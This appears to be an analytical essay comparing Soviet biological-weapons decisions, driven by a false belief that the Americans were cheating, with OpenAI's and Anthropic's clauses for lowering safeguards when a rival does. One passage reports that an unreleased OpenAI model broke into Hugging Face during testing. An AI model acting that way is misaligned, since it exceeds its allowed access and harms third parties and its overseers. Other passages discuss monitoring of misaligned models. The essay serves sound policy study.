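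American publications also caused misunderstandings. In 1970 a journal for US Army officers led with a speculative article about future biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers read the American one the same way. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals claimed in an American magazine that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons". Their evidence came from Pentagon budget documents of 1963 and 1970, which could not show what the Americans had done since signing the treaty.

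The best-known participant is Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992 and later wrote a memoir. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the Soviets assumed that the American programme had continued despite the ban. Alibek is not always reliable, and Leitenberg rejects his claims about long-range missiles with biological warheads in a set of slides. But Alibek was in a good position to know what his colleagues assumed, and the interviews support him on this point.

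### The American deception

The United States helped to spread the false belief. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army tried to deceive Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological weapons research by feeding misleading information to Soviet intelligence, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement, the messages falsely claimed that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme.

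The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg could not establish how it ended, or whether anyone sent the Soviets a message to correct the earlier ones. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

The deception plausibly influenced Soviet leaders, because they approved the expansion only months after it ended. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, they called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying that it may have led to a massive expansion of the work on anthrax, which is usually fatal when inhaled and not treated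 promptly.

Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The officials and senior scientists he interviewed had given no sign that it mattered, and the Central Committee documents he had seen did not mention it. The documents are weak evidence, because they date from 1986 to 1992 and could easily have omitted a 1970 intelligence report. The two judgements are also compatible, since the deception could have encouraged the anthrax work without determining whether the Soviet Union would keep the treaty.

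### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Soviet officials said people had fallen ill after eating meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. In March 1980 the state news agency TASS dismissed American suspicions as "A Germ of Lying".

The official story convinced some independent experts. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence for an accident. He doubted the CIA's sources, and in 1988, after Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States, he called the meat explanation completely plausible. But he kept asking to investigate on site, and his team reached the city in June 1992.

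In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues used interviews with families, gravestones and local pathologists' autopsy notes to map where patients had probably been during the day. About nine in ten had been inside a narrow zone, 4 kilometres long, that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line.

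Investigators inferred the date of the release from a few victims, men who neither lived nor worked in the zone but had attended military reserve classes there that began on 2 April. Between that day and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the line of victims only on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. Wampler and Blanton report that people involved in the Soviet programme later said the release happened because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

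The Soviet doctors reported 64 deaths. The Russian government later compensated the families of 68 people. Meselson and colleagues counted 66, because they left out three people on the government's list whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man. Early press reports of a thousand deaths were far too high.

Secrecy probably increased the death toll. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more people if they had known what had happened. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. By the end of that day, at least 21 of the people listed in Meselson's table had died.

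In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, said the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. He said that after the accident the head of the KGB got the defence minister to order the facilities scrapped, but that the work moved to another region. Some officers never accepted that military work was the cause. In 1998 a general in the Russian defence ministry said he had used a computer to compare three explanations, and that the most likely was sabotage meant to discredit the laboratory.

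The belief that the Americans were secretly developing biological weapons too helped to justify dangerous work next to people who did not know about it, though nothing suggests that it made anyone careless about the filter. After the accident, Soviet leaders moved the work, but there is no sign that they asked whether the belief was true.

### Who needed the belief

The Soviet claim about American cheating may have been a sincere error, since Soviet officials repeated it to each other in secret as well as to their staff. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote in a secret memo about the programme to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the United States was doing the same. But Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, describes the memo as a very selective account, so its secrecy does not prove that Zaikov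 believed what he wrote.

Senior Soviet intelligence officers may not have believed the claim that the American programme continued. Zilinskas thinks they must have seen raw reports showing that it had ended, but may not have passed them on. This is an inference, because nobody has published these reports, but Soviet intelligence never located an American weapons site between 1971 and 1992. The Soviet government also had a record of inventing such charges. In the early 1950s it accused the United States of using biological weapons in Korea, and according to its own documents from 1953, the accusation was fraudulent.

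The weapons also did not suit a country that feared an American biological attack. A secret arsenal cannot deter anyone, and Leitenberg found no evidence that these weapons could have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska. Many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed thought the target was China.

The claim makes more sense as a way to recruit and reassure staff. The briefings appealed to patriotism and offered no proof, which suggests that the briefers wanted loyalty from scientists more than an assessment of the threat. Biopreparat had different cover stories for people with different levels of clearance. The story for those with the least clearance was that an institute did civilian work, and the next was that it worked on defence against biological weapons. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive, and at one institute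 they made up 30 of the 4,200 staff.

Fewer people probably believed these cover stories than the clearances suggest. Domaradskij remarked that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. A scientist who had guessed the truth could no longer take comfort in the story that the work was civilian or defensive, but could still take comfort in the idea that the Americans had started it. This explains why the KGB kept repeating that claim, but not why the leadership approved the expansion.

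Yuri Ovchinnikov's ambitions help explain the expansion. He was a gifted chemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and he wanted money for modern biology, which political interference had crippled for decades. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that new biological techniques were vital to national defence. He supposedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits that the quotation may be apocryphal. But several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons and saw them as a route to power and funding.

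His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Zilinskas argues that Smirnov probably told them the Americans had only moved their programme into universities and private companies. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. No record of these discussions is available, so this account rests on what Smirnov stood to gain and how the Soviet system usually worked.

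The programme began without an American rival in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one, except possibly France. The end of the American programme could also be a reason to expand the Soviet one, because it offered a chance to gain an advantage that no other country had. Officials could therefore support the Soviet programme either to keep up with the Americans, if they thought the Americans were cheating, or to get ahead, if they thought the Americans had stopped. Correcting the false belief that the Americans were cheating might not have changed the decision.

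The institutional explanation therefore fits the decision to expand better than sincere error does. Still, many people in the laboratories probably believed what they heard, which made the programme easier to staff. The same claim could be an honest mistake for a junior scientist, a recruiting tool for a KGB officer and a budget argument for a general, so there is no single answer to whether "the Soviets" believed it.

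### Why almost nobody could check

There was plenty of evidence that the United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme, but people who believed it continued in secret could explain that evidence away. The closure of army laboratories, for example, did not rule out that the work had moved to universities and companies. The US Air Force had reasoned similarly when satellites and spy planes failed to find Soviet missiles. The treaty also allowed defensive research, so American scientists kept studying dangerous diseases after the offensive programme ended, and a suspicious observer could see this work as a cover.

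The Soviet programme itself made suspicions of a secret American programme more plausible. Officials who knew about Biopreparat knew that a large country could hide weapons work behind a civilian organisation for years, and they had little reason to think the Americans could not do the same.

Few people could challenge the claim. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was illegal. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the treaty's articles setting out what was banned. A scientist who doubted the briefings had no safe way to ask for evidence, and most officials who might have asked did not know the programme existed. According to Leitenberg's slides, only four people at the top knew everything by 1990, and military officials habitually lied even to the Politburo.

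Secrecy prevented correction most clearly in January 1990, when the Soviet foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information about biological weapons with the United States and telling other countries that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak. According to Hoffman, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had such weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

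An exchange of laboratory visits was one of the few ways Soviet leaders could find out whether the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons. But the Americans would have wanted to see Soviet laboratories in return, which would have revealed the illegal programme. To protect the programme, Soviet officials had to refuse a chance to check one of its main justifications, the belief that the Americans still had a programme of their own.

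In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying its stocks of biological weapons, because a future treaty on chemical weapons might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a deadline of 18 months, which officials then extended repeatedly, and the advanced research continued. The leadership was responding to the risk that others would discover the Soviet programme, and there is no sign that anyone had changed their mind about the American one.

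### Defectors, inspections and visits

The secret began to come out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow in May 1990. When Alibek brought the official reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took talking points on biological weapons to a meeting with the US secretary of state, James Baker. They included the statement "We have no biological weapons" and an offer of visits to any site the Americans had named.

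The first American and British visits took place in January 1991, and the experts came home more suspicious. That December a Soviet team, including Alibek, visited American sites in return, among them Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the American programme. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the trip convinced him that the Americans had ended their offensive work. He left the Soviet programme soon afterwards. He told this story as a defector living in the United States, where it was welcome, but he also made a serious sacrifice by changing sides, which is some reason to believe him.

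The visits had much less effect on the people in charge. Early in 1992 two of the programme's leaders advised Yeltsin to continue it, even though the supposed rival had just opened its laboratories to Soviet experts. Yeltsin admitted the violation and promised in an April decree to obey the treaty, but he let the officials who had run the programme keep their posts.

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on further visits, including to each other's sites. According to Leitenberg, Russian negotiators turned this reciprocity into an obstacle by demanding detailed rules before anyone could enter Russian military laboratories and asking for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks had collapsed by 1996, and Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the military institutes were still closed to foreigners.

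The United States and Russia made formally similar requests to inspect each other. Reciprocity would have been reasonable if both sides had wanted to find out what the other was doing, but the Russian military could use it to sustain its suspicions of the Americans and keep its own laboratories closed.

After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials withdrew Yeltsin's admission and said the Soviet programme had only ever been defensive. In 2012 Putin's government announced plans for new kinds of weapons, including "genetic" ones. Zilinskas reports that some Russian commentators supported the plans, arguing that the United States was already developing such weapons.

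## OpenAI's rule for lowering safeguards when a rival does

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, added a competitor clause to its published safety framework in April 2025. The clause is an attempt to set out when the company may weaken its safeguards because a rival has built a dangerous system without comparable ones. Soviet officials never had to write a comparable rule stating what evidence about the American programme would justify or end their own. By 2025 OpenAI had worried about dangerous rivals for ten years, and it had once drawn a very different conclusion from that worry.

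### Worries about Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email later published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman thought that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay.

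These two sentences make the arrive-first argument. Altman's email didn't explain why he thought so badly of Google, but Musk, who founded OpenAI with him later that year, had his own reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him as writing that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be really bad news because of the lab's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also feared that Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, could create a dictatorship.

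Musk gave another reason for founding OpenAI in court in April 2026, saying that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, since he had sued OpenAI two years earlier for betraying its nonprofit mission, and his case depended on what OpenAI was for. The emails are better evidence because they date from the time, but they are also a selection. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* explains that some came out through the lawsuit and others through OpenAI's blog posts.

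Musk worried mainly about who would control a powerful AI system, and much less about how carefully Google would test one. A rival can answer a complaint about missing tests by publishing some, but Google could have done little to ease a fear about its leaders' ambitions except leave the field. This reason for racing was therefore unlikely to go away.

In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. The board would include Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders. As Altman described it, the rule did not depend on what Google was doing.

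### The promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most valuable work better than people. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

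The promise follows from the argument for racing, since a developer that races only because its rivals are careless has no reason to race against a careful rival. OpenAI publicly accepted that consequence, which few companies would do.

But OpenAI would also decide which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI expect developers to underrate their competitors' safety measures. If OpenAI did so, it might never find a project that qualified, and the rule that would slow it down might never apply. The same mistake would make it easier to conclude that a rival lacked comparable safeguards, which the 2025 clause requires before OpenAI can relax its own.

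For some years OpenAI cited the promise as a reason to trust the company. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the promise among the parts of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. In late April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, these omit the promise to step aside and imply that the company will put staying competitive first if it must. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a wider shift of focus towards economic and social questions. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise still binds the company. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever found a project that met the promise's terms.

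### The four requirements of section 4.3

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

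Section 4.3 applies when another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area if it meets four requirements.

| Requirement | Who judges it | What would prove it unmet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did | OpenAI | Evidence that the rival's system was less capable, or better protected, than OpenAI thought |
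| The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | OpenAI | Severe harm that would not otherwise have happened, which is very hard to establish |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | Anyone who knows about the change | A change that OpenAI made without announcing it |
| OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to validate this | OpenAI, then whoever reads what it shares | A fair comparison in which the rival came out ahead |

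The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, would advise on these judgements. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints its members for one-year terms, makes all final decisions and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. This is a weaker check than the 2015 plan, under which nobody could have released a dangerous technology until the board agreed. OpenAI may ask outside experts for an opinion, but section 4.3 does not oblige it to.

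OpenAI does not define "rigorously confirm", and how hard it is to confirm anything depends on what the rival has released. If the rival has published its model's weights, OpenAI can download them and test how easily the safeguards can be removed. If the rival sells access to a model on its own servers, OpenAI can check what the model refuses to do, but not how the rival monitors its users. If the rival has released nothing, OpenAI has to rely on leaks, the rival's own claims and guesswork. The clause covers all these cases, because it applies to a rival that might "develop or release" a dangerous system. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases and omits the company's duty to share information validating its claim to be safer.

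The requirement about overall risk is the rule's main constraint, but outsiders could not easily test whether OpenAI had met it. OpenAI gives no number for what would "meaningfully" increase that risk. Relaxing a safeguard against misuse adds little risk only if the people it would have stopped can get the same help from the rival, so OpenAI would have to predict what attackers will do. Severe harm is so rare that several years without any would be weak evidence that the prediction was right. If an attacker did use OpenAI's model, the company could still argue that the same person would otherwise have used the rival's.

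This reasoning does not apply to harm a system might cause by itself. The framework also requires safeguards against misaligned models, for example before wide internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. Weakening these safeguards would nearly always add risk, whatever the rival had done, but section 4.3 does not distinguish between the two kinds of harm.

Public acknowledgement is much easier to check. OpenAI would not have to name the rival or publish its evidence, but employees would know if it made a change without announcing it. They may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and they may report suspected violations through an internal procedure.

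Safeguards are of several kinds, which makes it hard to say whose are "more protective." One developer may train its model to refuse more requests, while another checks customers' identities and bans them faster. Each could sincerely believe its own safeguards were stronger, and if both had a clause like OpenAI's, each could use that belief to justify lowering them. The shared information might reveal this, though OpenAI doesn't say how much must be shared or with whom.

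### A floor set by the least careful developer

OpenAI says it will keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This requirement prevents a simple version of that race, in which each company undercuts the other. But it also means that the rival's safeguards determine the minimum for OpenAI's.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 serious attempts at misuse, and a careless rival's stop 40. OpenAI could lower its own to 41 and still meet the requirement to be more protective than the rival. If a third developer then released an equally capable system whose safeguards stopped only 10, OpenAI could go down to 11. Each time, OpenAI would also have to conclude that overall risk had not meaningfully increased. That condition is the hardest of the four to check, and it alone would keep OpenAI from lowering its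 safeguards nearly to the level of the least careful company in the industry. If several developers adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lower the minimum for all of them.

Section 4.3 also does not require OpenAI to keep checking whether the reason for lowering its safeguards still holds, or to restore them if it does not. The reason could disappear if the rival added safeguards, withdrew its system or turned out to have been safer than it looked. OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least once a year and could notice such a change then, but it is not required to look for one. The Manhattan Project had a similar gap, since nobody was responsible for asking whether the work should continue once the German threat had ended.

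In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk under this framework, it must record why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. Under a similar rule for section 4.3, OpenAI would record what the rival had done and what news about the rival would cancel the adjustment.

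The governance framework has no competitor clause. If a model's remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not release it without further safeguards. If OpenAI relaxed its own policy under section 4.3, it might therefore still fail the standard it wrote for regulators. How much protection this gives is uncertain, because OpenAI sets the acceptable level, and its risk assessments may draw on "market analyses" and "insights from other deployed models".

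### Rivals in ordinary decisions

OpenAI may seldom need section 4.3, because its ordinary decisions under section 4.2 already take rivals into account. Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group has to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers what the model can do, how it might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. It also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of those models' safeguards.

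Section 4.2 doesn't specify whether this should lead to stronger or weaker safeguards. A dangerous rival could justify stronger ones, for instance if attackers might combine the two systems. But a high baseline is more likely to make any one company's addition look small. OpenAI puts no number on "sufficiently", so the group could accept a safeguard that it would have rejected if no rival had a similar model. On paper, OpenAI would not have adjusted its requirements, so it would not have to meet the conditions of section 4.3.

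The standard of evidence is also lower for an ordinary decision, since OpenAI needs only whatever public evidence exists. A rival that keeps its safeguards secret might therefore appear to have none. The US Air Force faced a comparable problem with Soviet missile sites and tended to interpret missing evidence in whatever way suited it.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning and any other decisive context about the model, so a full account would mention a competitor whose influence had been decisive. But OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes. If it said only that the safeguards were "sufficient", an outsider could not tell whether they would have been sufficient a year earlier.

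The capability thresholds are better protected against this kind of drift. To decide whether a model has reached the High level in biology, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots. A rival's release therefore can't lower OpenAI's rating of its own model's capability, though it can change how much protection OpenAI thinks the model needs.

### The reaction in April 2025

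The clause drew criticism within a day. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused AI companies of openly racing to build systems they could not control, despite admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

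Their suspicion is reasonable, but the clause on its own doesn't prove it. A company that planned to lower its safeguards whenever a rival did would have had no reason to promise an announcement. Goldman and Kahn's article left out the conditions, which made the permission look broader than it was. The article also reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds.

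Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting close to posing them. In the same update, OpenAI had stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of some modified models, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

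The best argument for OpenAI's rule concerns models that anyone can download. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that gives expert help with dangerous viruses, and other people soon remove its refusals. If OpenAI's model refuses the same questions, an attacker with suitable hardware can use the rival's model, while a vaccine researcher who relies on OpenAI's product gets no help. The refusal then hurts honest users and protects almost nobody. A developer that could never revise it would have to keep it even after it had stopped serving its purpose.

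In this example OpenAI could also meet its own conditions fairly well. It could test the rival's model directly, relax only the refusals that had become pointless, and keep monitoring for customers who seemed to be planning an attack. The argument gets weaker as the rival's system becomes harder to obtain or less useful to an attacker. It doesn't justify matching a competitor's unreleased model, or spending less on controlling OpenAI's own. A narrower clause, limited to misuse and to systems that outsiders can test, would still have allowed nearly everything the argument justifies.

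The clause might also discourage rivals from releasing dangerous systems without proper safeguards. OpenAI says one of its aims is to reinforce responsible practices across the industry. A rival that released such a system would risk OpenAI announcing it publicly, and any advantage over OpenAI might not last, since OpenAI could lower its own safeguards too. But a rival that wants everyone to have fewer restrictions would welcome that, and one that doesn't mind embarrassment would lose little.

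### What other developers wrote

Google DeepMind has taken rivals into account less explicitly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers used similar ones. Google DeepMind added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. The point is fair, particularly for security, since protecting one company's model achieves less if a thief can steal an equivalent model from another company. But the statement left Google more freedom than OpenAI's clause leaves OpenAI, because Google did not promise to confirm what a rival had done, announce a change or stay more protective than the rival.

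Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If other companies' models count when deciding what is unique, a rival's release could keep Meta's model below the threshold without Meta having to relax a safeguard or announce a change. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inspire its own criteria for which risks to track. One criterion is that a harm must be "net new", but OpenAI judges this against what people could do without any frontier AI, which avoids the problem.

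### After the rewrite of August 2026

OpenAI is not known to have used section 4.3. Because the section requires a public acknowledgement, the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used it. It is much weaker evidence about section 4.2, under which rivals could have influenced many decisions without any such acknowledgement.

OpenAI said in its May 2026 governance framework that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Less than three months later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* and needed an approach that went beyond it. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI made this change because one of its unreleased models had broken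 into another company, Hugging Face, during testing, and because a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

Both causes concerned OpenAI's own systems, whereas the competitor clause covers danger raised by another company's carelessness. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made its requirements stricter in response to alarming internal evidence about models it had not released. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it was monitoring. OpenAI accepted this extra computing, and delays to its research, without first requiring its competitors to do the same.

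Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards while expecting others to build equally dangerous systems. A belief about rivals therefore doesn't have to lower a developer's standards, and it can be a reason to strengthen everyone's defences.

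The announcement did not mention section 4.3. OpenAI had expected to update the 2025 framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it had not yet done so on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might already have reached that level. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, with possible review by the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by the board's safety committee. By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version of the framework, so the competitor clause was probably still in force. OpenAI had become much more cautious in practice, but it had not publicly given up the option of lowering its safeguards if a rival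 did.

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI proposed a different way to deal with such a rival. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds, partly to keep careful companies from losing out commercially. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI said it would be better not to build superhuman AI than to risk losing control of the future, and urged other leading developers to adopt the same principle. If they all did, nobody would need a competitor clause. If one refused, OpenAI would have to choose between that principle and the permission it gave itself in 2025 to lower its safeguards, and it has not said which it would follow.

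## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023–2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company, in September 2023, nineteen months before OpenAI added its competitor clause. In the original version, Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. By February 2026 it had decided that it could not promise to pause alone, because less careful companies would continue.

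The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on American rules for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 applied to its models in 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and it required security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to defeat. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 later.

### The emergency clause of 2023

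In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Neither promise depended on other developers stopping.

In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out the argument that a developer adds little risk when others are already dangerous. It would measure a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI systems. It might lower a model's level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count information available from other companies' language models, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. Anthropic wrote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

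The policy had one exception. Anthropic "could envisage" substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful for stopping the threat. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The think tank IAPS described this as a narrow case.

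The arrive-first argument is sound under much the same conditions, when the rival's hazard is very high and the developer's own system can protect others. Consulting a government would also have meant showing the evidence to someone with less to gain from the answer.

### The broader clause of 2024

The second version took effect in October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called it more flexible, while "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that this version also widened the exception. Both write for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but the views are their own.

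Under footnote 17 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its own safety requirements if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world. The reasoning is that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did lower its requirements, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

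Anthropic could now relax its safeguards in response to an ordinary competitor, not only a rogue state. It no longer had to consult a government first or show that its own AI would help, and the footnote doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be that the rival is dangerous. OpenAI's later clause at least requires rigorous confirmation.

The footnote also relies on the added-risk argument that Anthropic had rejected a year earlier. Its assumption that the added risk would be small is plausible mainly for misuse.

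Readers could easily miss the change. The policy's summary described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without sufficient safeguards, but the exception was in a footnote to the rules for amending the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists the most notable changes of October 2024, including new testing intervals and internal reports, but does not mention the wider exception.

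### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans differ widely from what it recommends for all developers. One threshold concerns a model that could significantly help a team of experts make biological weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to succeed. This would probably require security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses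 of the model, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats.

An appendix sets out when rivals' behaviour would lead Anthropic to do more. Two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety that Anthropic cannot yet match. Anthropic also commits to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if adopting it would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than it was for the competitor, but this does not necessarily require a delay.

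| Version | What must be true of rivals | Evidence required | Who decides | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To loosen: a clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI can help to stop it | A "compelling case", public if possible | The board, after consulting the company's trust and governments | Pause or delay until safeguards are ready |
| 2.0–2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | To loosen: another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and endangers the world | Not specified | The board, after consulting the trust, if the usual rules for changing the policy apply | Use equivalent interim safeguards, or withdraw the model and pause training |
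| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay: no competitor is close, or all close competitors are demonstrably careful | "Clear" or "strong" evidence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust as well if marginal risk plays a major role | Keep existing protections and publish goals and risk assessments |
| 3.1–3.4 (April to July 2026) | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0; from 3.2 the trust can also request an outside review | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases |

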